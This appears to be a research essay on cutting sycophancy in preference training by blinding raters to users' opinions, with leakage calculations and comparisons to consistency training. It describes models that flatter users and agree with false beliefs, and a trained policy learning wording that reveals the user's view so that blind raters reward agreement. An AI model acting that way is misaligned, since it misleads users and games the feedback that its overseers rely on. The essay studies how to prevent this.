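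Editing out an opinion is riskier than editing out a name. The compliment is part of what is wrong with B, and a rater who never sees it can't mark B down for it. The trained model could then flatter users without being penalized. A team that edits responses would need to have the originals rated separately for tone, and nobody seems to have tried that either.

### Opinion-swapped prompts

A developer can also write a second copy of the prompt in which the user has always believed that weight makes no difference. A model rater scores both responses under each copy, and the developer requires each response to get the same score under both.

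Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried this with race and gender in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the person's race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a reward model's scores. Ordinary training made its responses more helpful but also widened the differences in how it treated the groups.

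Averaging a response's scores under the two prompts reduced stereotypes, but the model started adding whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary about race or gender. Demir and colleagues suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts. Averaging also doesn't penalise unequal treatment. A response that scores 4 for one user and 0 for the other averages 2, so it ranks above a response that scores 1.5 for both.

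Requiring equal scores has a different problem. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between responses' scores under the same prompt, so a reward model could add 10 to every score under one prompt and still predict exactly the same choices. A response that scores 12 under that prompt and 2 under the other may therefore have been treated equally.

The most successful method avoids this by making every comparison under one prompt. For a prompt about a woman, it takes the responses the model wrote about a man, rewords them to refer to a woman, and scores them alongside the responses written about her. Any remaining gap in scores comes from the responses. Model judges rated this method's answers the most even-handed, and on other prompts it earned about the same reward as ordinary training. It slowed the growth of bias but didn't stop it.

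Opinions are harder to swap than pronouns, because "you're right" becomes false when the user's belief changes. A simpler rule for the pendulum prompt would be that A must outscore B by the same amount in both copies. If A leads by 1 when the user has the misconception, it should also lead by 1 when the user doesn't. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the lead.

That rule is untested, but Gaebler and colleagues measured something close to it. They had models rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Penalizing sycophancy more heavily in the training reward substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings but did not eliminate it.

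### A blind round before an informed one

French orchestras hold the first round of auditions behind a screen, and many let the jury see the finalists. A rater could likewise choose between two responses after seeing only the question, then read the full prompt and judge whether the response suits the user. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) uses the same two steps for pictures. One call to a model describes the image without the accompanying text, and a second call receives both the description and the text. The design is untested for rating responses to opinionated users.

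If the informed rater could change the blind rating freely, the bias would return, as partly happened when Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 overrule its blind copy. The Hubble telescope's panels can only flag a team as unqualified once they have ranked the proposals, and can't make any other change. Under a similar rule, an informed rater could reject an explanation too advanced for a ten-year-old, but couldn't promote B for agreeing with the user.

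The informed rater also shouldn't see the blind score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores in a model judge's prompt make its rating less independent. Using a fresh copy of the model for the informed round solves this. With human raters, a second person would have to do that round, which roughly doubles the cost.

### Hiding the opinion from the reward model only

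Developers could instead let raters see everything and delete the opinion only from the reward model's input. This would cost less because they could reuse the ratings they already have.

But the reward model would learn the raters' average verdict, including their bias. Suppose raters choose the wrong answer, B, over the correct answer, A, 60% of the time when the user has the misconception and 10% of the time when the user has the correct view. If the two kinds of user are equally common, B wins 35% of comparisons and the reward model favours A. If nine in ten users who state a view have the misconception, B wins 55% and the reward model favours B for everyone, including users who gave no opinion.

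This version is also untested, but researchers have tried to make the reward model itself ignore the opinion. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that separates the features that should affect a score from those that shouldn't. Its scores were much less sensitive to length and sycophancy than those of the comparison models. Fein and colleagues had less consistent results when they deleted a direction for agreement inside existing reward models. In the AllenAI model, this cut the rate of siding with a wrong suggestion from 50% to 36% on general-knowledge questions, but raised it from 76% to 89% on maths questions.

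Teams that hide the user's opinion from raters should probably hide it from the reward model as well. Blind ratings would not directly train the reward model to favour agreement, but it usually starts as a language model, which may already favour answers that agree with the user.

### How much leakage a blind step can stand

As an invented example, suppose raters who see the user's mistaken opinion prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and blind raters prefer it 30% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or +0.41, when raters see the opinion and ln(0.3 / 0.7), or −0.85, when they don't, so blinding turns a reward for agreeing into a penalty.

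Now suppose that some responses reveal the opinion, and that raters who notice it behave as if they had read it in the prompt:

```
share won by the agreeing answer = 0.6 × leakage + 0.3 × (1 - leakage)
```

| Comparisons that reveal the opinion | Agreeing answer wins | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | −0.85 |
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 |
| 60% | 48% | −0.08 |
| Two thirds | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 54% | +0.16 |
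| All | 60% | +0.41 |

When leakage exceeds two thirds, the ratings reward agreement again. This threshold is lower for questions that blind raters find hard. If they choose the agreeing answer 45% of the time because its argument is persuasive, the threshold falls to one third.

### Three differences from reviewing and auditions

The table treats leakage as fixed, which is roughly true for a journal. An author can drop hints to help reviewers recognise them, but submits only a few papers a year. A model in feedback training still sees the user's opinion and gets scores for a huge number of responses, so it can learn which wording reveals that opinion to the rater.

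The average gap of −0.32 at 40% leakage doesn't show how that would happen. The reward model's input includes the wording, so it can learn to give +0.41 to agreeing answers that reveal the user's view, −0.85 to agreeing answers that don't, and 0 to correcting answers. Suppose the model being trained initially corrects the user half the time, and 40% of its agreeing answers reveal the view. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^(strength × reward), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

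| Strength of training | Corrects the user | Agrees without revealing the view | Agrees and reveals the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% | 32% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 3 | 42% | 2% | 56% |

Agreement first falls from 50% to 46%, then rises to 58%. A team that checked only early in training would think the blind step had worked. Real reward models would separate the two kinds of answer less cleanly, which should slow the change. New blind ratings wouldn't prevent the rise, because raters would recognise the same wording. Penalising any response that reveals the user's view would also penalise honest answers that explain the user's mistake.

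Raters also need some facts about the user, whereas reviewers can usually do without facts about the author. If the user adds that they are building a clock and can't change the length of the rod, a response that suggests a shorter rod is useless, even if its physics is correct. A developer therefore has to sort what users say before hiding any of it. Demir and colleagues sorted their prompts by whether the answer should ignore race or gender, must consider it, or may do either. When they trained on a mixture but applied their methods only to the first kind, the model kept its quality on prompts where the answer depended on the group. That suggests selective hiding can work, although someone has to decide which facts matter, and people will disagree about some of them.

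Finally, a developer can rerun a model rater without the opinion, which no one can do with a juror. If the rater picks B when the opinion is visible and A when it is removed, the developer can send that pair to a person or look up the physics.

People can't provide such a clean comparison because their choices vary too much. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If a person changed their mind after a team deleted the opinion, the deletion might not be the cause.

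### The case against blinding

The most serious objection to blinding is that a rater with less context gives worse feedback. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this by having a model revise its answers using a judge's comments. The original answers met 84% of the stated constraints. When the judge couldn't see the task, revision lowered this to 70%, whereas telling the model to revise without any comments raised it to 87%. The loss was nearly as large when the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints.

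A better judge didn't solve the problem. In a separate test, three judges assessed whether statements matched their sources. They scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The scores were this close even though some of the judges cost at least ten times as much as others.

These results are a strong argument against deleting goals, constraints or source material. They are much weaker evidence against deleting opinions, because knowing that the user thinks heavier pendulums swing faster doesn't help a rater check the physics. Kumar and colleagues also found that the most relevant 11% of a source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors, so judges can work with much less text if the relevant parts are kept. But an automatic editor could delete a constraint by mistake, and if it did this in 5% of prompts, the harm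 there could outweigh a small reduction in sycophancy elsewhere.

Blind ratings may also be noisier. No experiment has compared the noise in ratings made with users' opinions shown and hidden, and the evidence from peer review is mixed. Reviewers disagreed more after ICLR hid names, but not in Uchida's randomised trial. If a fifth of the blind raters in the worked example chose at random, the agreeing answer would win 34% of the time instead of 30%, and the gap would shrink from −0.85 to −0.66. It would still favour the correct answer, but the team would need roughly 60% more comparisons to measure that preference equally well. Noise can also go unnoticed. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their choices, and that reward models learned the resulting errors with no visible change in the standard measures.

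A further objection is that raters may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in four others. One of the largest increases came after a later stage that uses automatic checks instead of raters, when the share of opinion questions on which the OLMo 3 model sided with the user rose from 82% to 94%.

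Blinding can't prevent sycophancy that comes from other stages. But this evidence shows only how ordinary ratings affected these models, and better ratings might remove some of the sycophancy that earlier stages introduced. In the worked example, a reward gap of −0.85 at a training strength of 1 would cut agreement from 50% to 30% if nothing leaked.

### Fact checks and other alternatives

For questions with known answers, giving the rater the answer may well help more than hiding the opinion. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six model judges rate answers already known to be correct. The judges gave 73.3% of them a high rating without the answer key and 97.5% with it. A key would settle the pendulum question, but keys are less suitable for open-ended work. Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct reference summary to a news article removed most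 of the benefit of seeing the article, perhaps because many different summaries can be good.

Nobody has directly compared answer keys with blinding, and a team can use both. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested often abandoned correct verdicts when a user suggested something else, so knowing the answer doesn't fully protect a rater. A team can also train the rater, as Zhou and colleagues did to make a reward model much more resistant to misleading features, though it may have overcorrected. None of these experiments involved training human raters.

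Developers can also correct the reward afterwards. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement with false beliefs that stops training from making such agreement more common. In the simplest case the penalty equals the reward gap, so a gap of +0.41 would become 0. The model would then agree with false beliefs as often as it did before training, while a blind step without leaks would make it agree less often. The penalty requires a detector that can tell when a response endorses a false belief. The derivation has not yet been tested in training.

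Some methods don't need raters. In consistency training, a model answers a question without the user's opinion and then learns to give the same answer when the opinion is included, which amounts to blinding the model. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, found that this made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic. Mohsin and colleagues rewarded models for staying close to the answers they gave without pressure, which made the models less likely to adopt a suggested wrong answer, by up to 17 points. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a reward calculated from a group of the model's own answers. This reward cut one measure of sycophancy from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy on prompts containing a user's statement from 80% to 93%. It would also preserve an error that the model already tended to make.

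Consistency training can teach a model to ignore users who are right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four kinds of consistency training on two small models. The training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. Blind raters could have the same effect on a model, because their ratings don't reward it for learning when a user's opinion is good evidence.

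For factual questions, answer keys and consistency training have better evidence behind them than blind raters do, so they are probably the place to start. Blind raters seem most worth trying on questions that have no answer key but that people can still judge, such as whether an argument holds up or a business plan makes sense.

### What to measure

Before changing its whole process, a team could randomly hide the opinion from half its raters and have both halves judge the same pairs. A shift from 60% to 30% would be obvious within a hundred comparisons or so. Detecting a shift from 56% to 50%, which is about the size of the preference that Sharma and colleagues found in crowdworkers, would take about 1,100 comparisons in each half. The team should then follow four measures:

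1. The guess rate, both before and during training. In the worked example, the blind step stops helping when raters recognise the user's view in two thirds of cases, which corresponds to 83% correct guesses if there are two equally common views. The team should look separately at the responses that win.
2. Agreement between raters. This shows how many ratings each pair needs, but it can't show whether blinding improved them. In the worked example, two raters would agree 52% of the time with the opinion visible and 58% without it. If the visible opinion had persuaded 90% of raters to choose the wrong answer, they would have agreed 82% of the time. Having some raters repeat their own judgements helps to separate carelessness from real differences in taste.
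3. Accuracy on questions with known answers. The set should include users who are right, users who are wrong and users who state a constraint, because a single average could hide a loss in one group. Results for each model rater also need to stay separate. Guerra and colleagues found that extra context pushed different judges in opposite directions, which an average would conceal.
4. Sycophancy after training. The clearest test is to train two models from the same starting point, one on blind ratings and one on ordinary ratings, and compare both with the model before training.

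The final test needs to vary where suggestions appear and how specific challenges are, and it needs to include written answers as well as multiple-choice questions. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, every suggestion in training came before the question, and two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the deference to wrong suggestions at the end of the prompt. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that models gave in more often when a challenge named a specific wrong answer. One method Demir and colleagues tried did well on forced choices but much worse when the model wrote full answers, which is what most users see.
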